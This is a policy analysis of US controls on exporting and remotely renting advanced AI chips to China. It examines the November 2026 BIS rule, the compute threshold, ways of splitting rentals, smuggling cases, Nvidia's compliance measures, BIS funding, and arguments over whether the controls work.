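The conditions still apply after the chips are sold, and they also restrict renting them out. They cover remote users located in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela; users anywhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places; and companies on the Entity List. A Chinese buyer may therefore have permission to use an H200 but face restrictions on renting it to another firm in China. This makes sense because BIS has examined the buyer but not the other firm.

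These conditions are hard to enforce. American officials need the Chinese government's cooperation to visit a data centre in China, and they can't see who logs in. BIS could refuse further licences to a buyer it caught breaking the conditions. That threat is strongest while the buyer still wants American chips, but Beijing has at times discouraged Chinese companies from buying them.

### The November 2026 rule

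*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed most of the gap. BIS issued the rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). (The administration now calls AI "super intelligence" in official documents.) The rule took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, which means it applies while BIS collects comments. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

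The BIS rule controls the chip and does not treat renting computing power as an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced AI chip needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that gives significant computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered there. The rule covers data centres anywhere in the world, and BIS will consider licence applications case by case.

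In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and deliberately avoiding the facts doesn't exempt a seller. BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly, including who owns them indirectly. Access through an intermediary still counts as access, so a data centre that knows its Singaporean customer is renting for Alibaba can't treat the customer as Singaporean.

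A data centre may also need a licence long after the chips arrive. Suppose a German operator buys 2,000 H100s for European customers, then a year later offers a company in Beijing remote access to 1,000 of them. The chips stay where they are, but the change of use triggers the rule. The rule applies even if the current owner had no part in the original export, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also applies if the American chips are built into a foreign server.

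Data centres that were already providing such services have 90 days from the effective date to get a licence, or until 17 February 2027. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to an operator that wants to expand, but it may matter less to one that already has all the chips it needs.

BIS's authority to impose this duty on existing services is likely to be challenged. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals "contestable", and operators who relied on the 2009 opinion have an obvious reason to object. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House of Representatives passed 369 to 22 in January 2026, would give BIS clearer authority by putting remote access under export control law.

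The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that a customer sees. Online shops and social networks use many chips for this, and BIS does not consider it the same kind of threat. But the same chip can rank videos and train a language model on the same day. The operator therefore has to know what its customer is running, which is harder to establish than who the customer is, and the customer may have good reasons not to reveal its data. The old exemption for cold medicines had a similar weakness.

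### What 12,000,000 means in chips

Computing power counts as significant when it exceeds 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP). BIS has used this measure since its October 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. For one chip,

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

The figure is a theoretical maximum, taken from whichever type of operation gives the highest result. Multiplying by the number of bits stops a chip from scoring higher just because it does simpler sums. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both give a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is then

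12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The same calculation for other Nvidia chips, based on their published speeds, gives:

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 2,400 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 330 |

Total processing performance (TPP) doesn't include memory or the speed of the connections between chips. The H200 therefore scores no higher than the H100, even though its larger and faster memory makes it better at running big models.

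The threshold is low compared with the large arrangements. INF Tech's roughly 2,300 Blackwell chips would be about seven times over it. But a company renting just under the threshold, with 759 H100s, could still do serious research. DeepSeek reported that V3's final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections. At that rate, 759 chips would need about five months. That figure excludes the experiments before the final run, and V3 is two years old and well behind today's best models. The company would struggle to keep up with a laboratory that has a hundred times as many chips.

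### Spreading the work over many data centres

The threshold applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres are linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator can't avoid the rule by putting 500 H100s in each of two buildings and running them as one system.

A customer can still split its rentals among unrelated operators. To get the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, it would need to rent just under the threshold at each of 14 unlinked data centres. This is another form of split purchasing, and each operator, like a pharmacy with a paper logbook, can count only its own sales. BIS's summary of the rule does not provide for a shared register of rentals. The customer wouldn't have to lie about being Chinese, because each rental would be below the limit.

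How much a customer would lose by splitting its work between sites depends on the task. Chips training one large model have to exchange results constantly, and ordinary connections between distant sites are far too slow for the usual methods. Researchers are finding ways around this. In 2023 a Google DeepMind team described DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips exchanged updates 500 times less often with little or no loss of quality, though on small models. If a customer used such a method across 14 sites, the sites might well count as linked. But the operators could be unaware that the customer was doing this, and the licence requirement depends on what they know.

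Other work is easy to split across data centres. A company can put a copy of a finished model in each one and send each user's question to whichever copy is free. It can also test small models separately, or use many sites to generate training data for a larger one. The threshold is therefore a better barrier to training one very large model than to running it for millions of people, though BIS says it is concerned about both.

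It is also unclear whether an operator should count customers' use together or separately. BIS's introduction refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" headquartered in a listed country and in another to "companies". Ten Chinese start-ups renting 100 H100s each at one site would exceed the limit if counted together, but none would come close if counted separately. Counting separately might also let a large company stay under the limit by renting through several subsidiaries at the same site. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up use to be major subjects of comment.

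Export law already forbids transactions meant to evade its rules, so a deliberate split could be illegal even if each part looks lawful. But someone would have to notice the pattern, and prosecutors would need evidence of intent. BIS could close the gap more directly by limiting each customer's total across all data centres, but operators in dozens of countries would then have to report their rentals to one place, and many would be reluctant to give an American agency a list of their customers.

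### Licences for five countries

Under the second main part of the rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. They need one however small the order and whoever will use the chips. The requirement therefore addresses smuggling as well as renting, and makes it harder to split a large rental among several data centres in Johor.

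Companies don't need this licence if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in the United States and the exporter meets reporting requirements. They still need one to rent above the threshold to Chinese companies. The exemption is easy to defend on enforcement grounds, because American prosecutors can reach an American parent company. It also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, and gives other companies a reason to fake an American parent.

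BIS can add countries to the list. It has also warned that it may punish governments that tolerate evasion, with import restrictions or tighter export rules. In giving this warning, BIS recognised that evasion could move to other countries. A data centre in Japan, for example, can still buy chips without a country licence and rent them to Chinese companies below the threshold.

### Objections from governments and industry

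Malaysia has the most to lose. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that operators should comply with the US rules. He also asked Washington to explain the licences and what data centres could still do for third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). His request is reasonable because it is unclear how to add up customers' use.

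Investors are already more cautious. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa (2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*) that projects relying on Chinese customers could have trouble getting funding. An unnamed former manager of a Malaysian data centre project said that up to half of the future capacity signed for in South-East Asia "may not happen". That is one person's guess, and the same source said that operators reserve more electricity than they are sure to need to lock in the price. Some of the capacity might therefore never have been built anyway.

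*美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026) reports that Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, predicted the rule would reduce demand at existing data centres as well as new ones. Washington intends the rule to lower Chinese demand. A stronger objection is that a local company with no Chinese customers must now wait for a licence that its American competitor doesn't need.

Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament on 1 December that he would accept American conditions on American companies but not similar limits on companies from China or elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He said the condition required chips made in Malaysia by American firms to go only to the United States. BIS's summary of the rule contains no such requirement, so he may have been referring to a different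 part of the trade talks. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, called American claims that his country had excess capacity "misguided and wrong".

Xinhua (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". "Long-arm jurisdiction" here means applying American law to a deal between, for example, a Malaysian data centre and a Chinese customer, neither of which is in the United States. The US government argues that the chips depend on American technology and are therefore subject to its conditions. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had been exploiting such gaps "for years". According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), China's commerce ministry has threatened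 unspecified countermeasures if the United States persists.

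## Which lessons carry over to AI chips

The November rule uses methods from older controls. Its computing threshold works much like a purchase limit, and data centres must now ask who owns their customers, as banks do. The success of these methods will depend on how AI chips differ from guns, cold medicine and machine tools.

| | Firearms | Drug precursors | Machine tools | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
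| Makers | Many, plus home workshops | Varies by chemical | Few for the most precise | Nvidia has an estimated 80–95% of the market |
| Unit price | A few hundred dollars | Under $10 for a box of tablets | Up to several million dollars | $25,000 or more |
| Amount a forbidden buyer needs | One | Grams to tons | One or a few | One server to thousands of chips |
| Useful life | Decades | One batch | Decades | Several years |
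| Traceability | Serial number leads to first buyer | Almost none after use | Serial number and requests for service | Serial number, and location if connected |
| Need for maker's support | Low | None | High | Moderate |
| Substitutes | Stolen, used or homemade guns | Other chemicals, imported drugs | Used machines, other countries' machines | Chinese chips, rented chips |
| Resale legal at destination | Not to a barred buyer | Not for making drugs | Usually | Yes, in China |

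AI chips are most like machine tools, but a serious buyer needs thousands of chips and depends less on the maker after buying them. The owner of a smuggled server can download most of the software, while a propeller mill needs spare parts for decades.

Smuggled chips also leave less evidence at their destination than guns do. Police recover guns and trace them, so researchers can count how many each shop supplied, but nobody recovers smuggled chips in China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) notes that researchers could expose chip smuggling to Russia because Ukrainian soldiers collected Russian military hardware, and that nobody in China has a similar reason to look. So even a rule that reduced chip diversion might have no visible effect for years.

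The argument that governments can hold down chip diversion depends on several claims, some much more certain than others. Nearly all the chips come from one company and a few server makers, which governments can pressure. The most worrying uses need thousands of chips, so small leaks do little harm and large ones are hard to hide. The available substitutes are worse. If sellers have good reasons to be careful and the enforcement agency has enough staff, a forbidden buyer should stay short of computing power.

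### One dominant maker

Nvidia usually sells its chips to companies such as Super Micro, which build them into servers and sell the servers, sometimes through several layers of distributors. According to Grunewald and Fist, large orders often involve a three-way negotiation between the buyer, the server maker and Nvidia. So unlike a gun maker, which never hears about a customer who buys 50 pistols, Nvidia may well know when someone wants 5,000 chips.

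Evidence from guns and drugs suggests that pressure on a few big sellers can work, as it did with the Chicago gun dealer stings and the 1995 closures of precursor suppliers. But nobody in government wanted to keep those suppliers in business. The U.S. government wants Nvidia to thrive, so it has to change how the company behaves rather than shut it down.

The supply chain is also much less concentrated after the chips leave their one maker, with hundreds of people in a position to let them through. A smuggler can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, and investigators may need years to expose it. One smuggler told The Information that he got thousands of chips from companies like Dell and Super Micro thanks to "strong personal relationships" with their sales representatives.

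Even so, Nvidia can see totals that nobody further down the supply chain can. In 2024, 18% of its revenue came from Singapore. Grunewald and Fist found this hard to explain by local demand, since only 300 AI companies had been founded in all of South-East Asia since 2013, compared with 394 in Germany. Some of the revenue is legitimate, because a multinational can pay through Singapore for chips that go elsewhere. Unlike a pharmacy with a paper logbook, Nvidia could add up sales across all its server makers if it required them to report their final customers, and it could refuse to supply those that didn't.

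Grunewald and Fist also want BIS to require a notification whenever controlled chips are exported, re-exported or transferred to a new owner. The resulting register would serve a similar purpose to the log of handgun buyers that Virginia kept to enforce its monthly purchase limit. It would still depend on honest reports, and a smuggler wouldn't report the last sale.

### How much a small leak matters

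A single diverted AI chip does very little by itself, unlike a diverted pistol, which can kill someone. The final training run of DeepSeek's V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours. Dividing that figure by the number of chips in a leak gives a rough estimate of how many hours those chips would need for a similar run.

| Diverted chips | Time to repeat V3's final training run |
|---|---|
| 8 (one server) | 40 years |
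| 56 (the university purchases that C4ADS found) | 6 years |
| 2,400 (the order the broker "William" described) | 7 weeks |

The first row overstates what eight chips can do, because they don't have enough memory to train such a model at all. An imperfect control is therefore more useful for chips than for guns. A control that stops 70% of gun diversion leaves each remaining gun as dangerous as before, but if it stops 70% of a laboratory's chips, the laboratory needs more than three times as long for the same training run or has to train a smaller model.

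The leak of AI chips to China has not been small. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for 2024 was much lower, at 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year, but their range ran from 1% to 40%.

Quantity also matters less for running a finished model than for training one. V3's 671 gigabytes fit in the memory of a single server with eight H200s. A military unit that already has a model could run it privately on one smuggled server, and no realistic control will stop every server. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Elizabeth Warren said she had not met a single American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI technology against the United States (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).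 Chip controls can't prevent all such use, but they can serve a more modest and still important aim by limiting how many large models China trains and how many people or machines can use them at once.

### Hiding thousands of chips

An eight-chip H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 10,000 chips need around 13 megawatts before cooling, roughly as much as 10,000 American homes. A building that holds that many chips is hard to hide from an electricity company or from anyone with satellite pictures.

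But once the chips are in China, their owner has little reason to hide them. Reselling them is legal there, and Grunewald and Fist report that Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments restrict what BIS can investigate in the country. Chips are also easy to hide on the way there. William's 2,400 chips would fill 300 servers weighing about 130 kilograms each, or 39 tonnes in total, which one large cargo aircraft can carry. Smugglers have relabelled such shipments as tea or toys.

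The chips' absence is harder to hide. A company in Malaysia that has bought thousands of chips should have a data centre full of servers, and an inspector can ask to see it. The broker in William's deal prepared for this by helping the Chinese buyer set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website and renting space in a data centre in case Nvidia's staff came to look. The chips stayed there for some weeks and then went to China.

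Smugglers can therefore easily pass a single early inspection. To keep up the pretence for five years, they would have to either leave the chips in Malaysia, which defeats the purpose, or maintain thousands of convincing dummies. Repeated visits or continuous location checks would make the size of these orders a problem for them.

### Chinese-made chips

Closing every smuggling route would achieve little if Chinese chips were as good and as plentiful as Nvidia's. In June 2025, Grunewald and Fist judged that the best banned chip was two to three times as fast for training as the best Chinese one, and that Nvidia's software was much better. By then, only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China had been trained on Chinese chips.

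Those figures are now 18 months old, and Chinese makers have gained customers. They held 41% of China's market for AI servers in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen to 55% from roughly 95% in 2022, according to *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026). These shares measure sales, not quality. For much of 2025, the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could lawfully buy was the H20, which Nvidia had deliberately made weaker, so some of the Chinese makers' gain came against a weakened product.

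Grey-market prices are better evidence of quality. In the large deals that Epoch AI priced, buyers paid 28% and 106% above the manufacturer's price for smuggled Nvidia chips. They probably would not have paid that much if a Chinese chip had served them as well. If the premium shrank without any rise in the supply of Nvidia's chips, that would suggest Chinese chips had caught up, but nobody has published a reliable price series for 2026.

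Quantity may be a bigger constraint than quality. Grunewald and Fist cite reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made between 2 million and 3 million dies (the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip) for Huawei. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies, and about three quarters of them survive assembly, so the dies would be enough for 750,000 to 1.1 million chips. American officials were investigating TSMC's role. If the reports are right, many of China's leading chips relied on dies that had themselves leaked past the controls.

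To replace that supply, Chinese factories need advanced chipmaking equipment, which the United States also controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security admits that its allies' controls on this equipment still don't match its own. It also fined the American company Applied Materials $252 million for illegally exporting some to a blacklisted Chinese firm. So substitutes are inferior for now, but that depends partly on a second set of controls that also leaks. Displacement should be slower than for methamphetamine, whose markets typically recovered within two years, because a chip factory takes years to build. Once built, however, it will keep producing even if Washington drops the controls.

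### Fines and warning signs

Grunewald and Fist argue that American law gives exporters a reason to know as little as possible about their customers. A seller commits a crime only if it breaks the rules wilfully. BIS can impose a civil fine without proving that a seller knew about the violation, but has reportedly been reluctant to do so.

In May 2025 BIS published advice to industry on preventing the diversion of AI chips, along with warning signs for data centres and cloud providers. Guidance doesn't create a new offence, but a company that has read the warning signs will struggle to claim later that it had no reason for suspicion.

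The maximum civil fine is twice the value of the sale or about $374,000, whichever is higher, according to *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026), testimony by the head of enforcement at BIS. Suppose a seller would make a $50 million profit on a doubtful $100 million sale and risks a $200 million fine. The sale is profitable on average unless the chance of being fined is above 25%. Peters told Congress that the fines were too low to deter, which may be true for cheap parts. But the maximum fine on a $1 billion order is already $2 billion, so for large chip sales the low chance of a fine is probably the bigger problem.

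That chance may be rising. In *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), Kessler, the head of BIS, testified that penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. BIS has also fined the engineering company Exyte $1.5 million because distributors passed its goods to a blacklisted Chinese chipmaker, according to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Imposes Admin Penalty for EAR99 Related Violations in China* (2026). Exyte didn't own the distributors, and it had reported the violations itself. This is much stricter than the treatment of American gun makers, whom Mexico could not hold responsible for sales by dealers. But companies may stop reporting their own mistakes if they expect to be fined for doing so.

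The company fines on Kessler's list involved chipmaking equipment, chip-design software, microelectronics and automotive software, not AI chips. Nvidia and the server makers have reason to think BIS might fine them, but they have not yet seen a large fine for selling chips to a front company.

Sellers may also drop a customer when they learn that officials suspect it. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. Nvidia calls the block voluntary and notes that it had not received an "is informed" letter, BIS's formal notice that a seller needs a licence to supply a particular customer. Members of Congress now want to know why BIS had not sent one. If officials already suspected Megaspeed in 2024, sending a letter then would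 have taken almost no effort and could have stopped a year of sales.

### Nvidia's new compliance programme

In November 2026, while Congress was investigating Nvidia, the company's board created a committee to oversee national security and export controls. Nvidia then announced that it would appoint a chief compliance officer, who will report to both the chief executive and the board, and that it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. The compliance officer should at least be able to say what checks Nvidia has made on a customer. When House members questioned Jensen Huang for 11 hours on 1 December, he could not recall or did not know what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed, according to the Republican majority's summary.

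Nvidia has also reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). This would rule out a company that exists only to serve Chinese customers. But a cloud company with $10 billion in revenue could still earn $4.9 billion from China, because the rule limits China's share of a company's revenue and not the amount of computing power it sells there.

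Nvidia will require foreign neoclouds to use the location software Fleet Intelligence, which covered just over 100,000 chips when Nvidia announced the requirement. Megaspeed alone reportedly imported at least 136,000, so the software will matter only if it covers many more chips.

The new caution may also not last. The gun shop in Milwaukee became more careful after a newspaper story, but its record worsened again once the public could no longer see the trace figures. Regularly publishing how many exported chips Nvidia can locate would be one way to keep up the pressure.

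### Paying informers

Grunewald and Fist propose rewards for people who report export violations. They base the idea on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's reward programme, which has helped the financial regulator collect between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011. A bipartisan bill introduced in the Senate in April 2025 would create a similar programme for export controls. They also suggest allowing *qui tam* lawsuits, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf and keeps part of the penalty.

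Rewards for informers suit chips better than guns, because a large chip scheme involves more people who could talk, and many of them earn ordinary wages. Grunewald and Fist think several of the 2024 smuggling cases could each have led to penalties above $200 million. A reward of 10% (an invented figure) on a $200 million penalty would be $20 million. In the Toshiba affair, the trading company's man in Moscow allegedly asked for money to keep quiet before he wrote to CoCom. A reward would give someone like him a legal way to make money from what he knows.

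But a percentage reward pays out only if the government can collect the fine. A shell company may have no money, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a defendant in the Super Micro case, is at large. Rewards should therefore work best against server makers, distributors and data centres with assets that American courts can reach. They are less likely to attract informers inside China, who would risk severe punishment. Someone also has to investigate the tips, and Kessler told Congress that his enforcement staff already had more leads than they could handle.

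### What BIS can afford

The Trump administration has asked Congress for a large increase in BIS's budget. The table uses figures from Grunewald and Fist, Peters, Kessler and Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. The years are fiscal years, which begin the previous October.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole bureau | $191 million | $235 million | $450 million |
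| Enforcement unit | $87 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | | 25 | 65 |

A Senate spending bill would provide most of the increase, with $414.2 million for the whole bureau, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

Current enforcement funding looks small compared with the trade it is meant to police. CyberScoop's *We’re only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* contrasts the $122 million for enforcement with the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case. Smugglers' profits would be a fairer comparison than the price of the goods. Grunewald and Fist estimate that profits from three reported cases in 2024 exceeded BIS's enforcement budget for that year, which had to cover all dual-use goods, not only chips.

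On the other hand, large buyers of chips, unlike pistol owners, are few enough to inspect. Suppose that 300 sites outside the United States (an invented number) hold most of the exported chips. Visiting each site three times a year would take 900 checks, about half of the 1,840 end-use checks that BIS carried out in the 2025 fiscal year. But BIS would have to give up other checks, and it would need people in the right places. In mid-2025, a single export control officer was responsible for all of South-East Asia and Australasia.

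Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick says new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Enforcement did bring in more than it cost in the 2025 fiscal year, with about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution against $87 million in spending. But a single $95 million fine on the software company Cadence made up almost nine tenths of that year's civil penalties. An agency that had to fund itself this way would be tempted to pursue rich companies with good records, because smugglers who work through shell companies leave little to collect.

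Even with more money, hiring and training investigators also takes time. GAO found that BIS had no long-term plan for its workforce and had last attempted one for the whole bureau in 2016. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* describes significant staff turnover and slower licensing. Funding can also be unreliable. In 2025 the White House withheld $20 million that Congress had approved, about a tenth of the bureau's budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*.

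A bigger budget won't help much if officials approve doubtful buyers. Mills reports that the Commerce Department allowed H200 sales to a Chinese firm whose Beijing office appeared vacant and whose owners had links to a fund on the department's blacklist. The optimistic argument is weakest today on enforcement capacity, though that is also what Congress could most easily change.

### Governments with little reason to help

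A state-backed buyer is less sensitive to price than a gun trafficker or a drug producer. At a mark-up of $25,000 a chip, 100,000 smuggled chips would cost China an extra $2.5 billion, which a large government can afford. But it still has to buy through people who want to keep doing business abroad and who can lose their companies or their freedom. Russia also used state money for its purchases, and its total imports of sanctioned products still fell by about a third.

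Third countries are a harder problem because data centres bring them investment, while most of the benefit of keeping chips from China goes to the United States. Some still act, as Singapore did in early 2025 when it arrested three people on suspicion of lying about the destination of $390 million worth of servers. BIS says that recent trade agreements require several countries to align their controls with American ones and cooperate on enforcement. Such agreements give governments a reason to act even if they don't share Washington's view of China.

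Governments may be less willing to cooperate with rules they consider arbitrary. The November rule names five risky countries without publishing the evidence against each, as Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out. The list can also send smugglers to countries that aren't on it. Grunewald and Fist cite a Bloomberg report that nearly 9,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia in six months through a pharmaceutical company in India, which is not on the list. In the drug precursor trade, each closure likewise moved some of the business to a place with weaker controls.

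### Delays for honest buyers

International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells Nvidia servers, opened a regional office in Malaysia in 2026. Its head of sales, Richard Rudometkin, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed the company's checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance" (*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). He worried about "vilifying an entire region" but supported safeguards that kept out bad buyers, and said his company would gladly use Nvidia's location software if it led to quicker approval.

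BIS took 62 days on average to process a licence application in 2025. If a chip is useful for five years, that delay uses up about 3% of its useful life, and a customer may lose more if a competitor gets its chips at once. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) warns that BIS is emphasising enforcement while engaging less with industry. That combination could raise costs without reducing diversion, since only honest exporters ask for advice. BIS answered 35,516 telephone and email enquiries in the 2025 fiscal year, about 15% more than the year before. The increase could mean that BIS was helping more exporters or that more of them were confused.

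These costs fall on relatively few buyers, each spending a great deal. Making pseudoephedrine prescription-only, by contrast, burdened millions of people with colds to stop a much smaller number of diverters. Even a thorough check of a company's ownership and building adds very little to the price of a $100 million chip purchase. The same check would add proportionally more for a small firm that wants two servers, so such a firm could reasonably get a simpler process.

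### Whether the controls defeat themselves

Some critics think stricter enforcement would backfire by strengthening Nvidia's Chinese rivals. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia buys from them instead, and they use the money to improve their chips. On this view, smuggling may even slow the rivals' growth. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen from about 95% to 55%, which seems to fit this view.

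But Chinese chipmakers' share of the market can rise while the total supply of chips falls. Suppose Nvidia's sales in China fall from 95 to 40 while Chinese makers' sales grow from 5 to 30 (invented numbers again). The Chinese share rises from 5% to 43%, close to the real figure, but the market shrinks by 30%, so Chinese AI companies have fewer chips to buy. American controls are also not the only cause of the rising share. Beijing has pushed for self-reliance for its own reasons, and it restricted imports of the H20 after Washington had allowed them again.

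The critics' case is stronger over ten years than over two. If the controls lead Chinese chips to match Nvidia's sooner, the United States is trading a lasting advantage for a temporary one. Whether that is happening depends on how quickly Chinese chipmakers would have improved without the controls, which nobody can observe.

Others hold that the controls work despite the leaks. Grunewald and Fist reject the view of many commentators that DeepSeek's success proved the controls had failed. They point out that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Chinese companies could import legally until October 2023 and which were only 10% to 30% less powerful than the equivalent chips elsewhere. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". This is a good answer about V3, but it is less useful for later Chinese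 models, whose developers have had to use some mix of old, smuggled, rented and Chinese-made chips.

Epoch AI's estimates give this side some support. If smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's, China had roughly 9% of the world's total at the end of 2025, even counting smuggled chips. That figure leaves out chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, and it doesn't show how much China would have bought if sales had been unrestricted.

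Both sides have to account for the chip sales that the US government approved. The House Foreign Affairs Committee said in November that Nvidia had sold at least 879,000 AI chips, with the Commerce Department's approval, to companies linked to the Chinese military, according to *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales* (Appel, 2026). Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 is 466,000. The two figures cover different chips, and the licensed ones may have been much weaker on average. But better checks for straw buyers and front companies would not have stopped any of the licensed sales.
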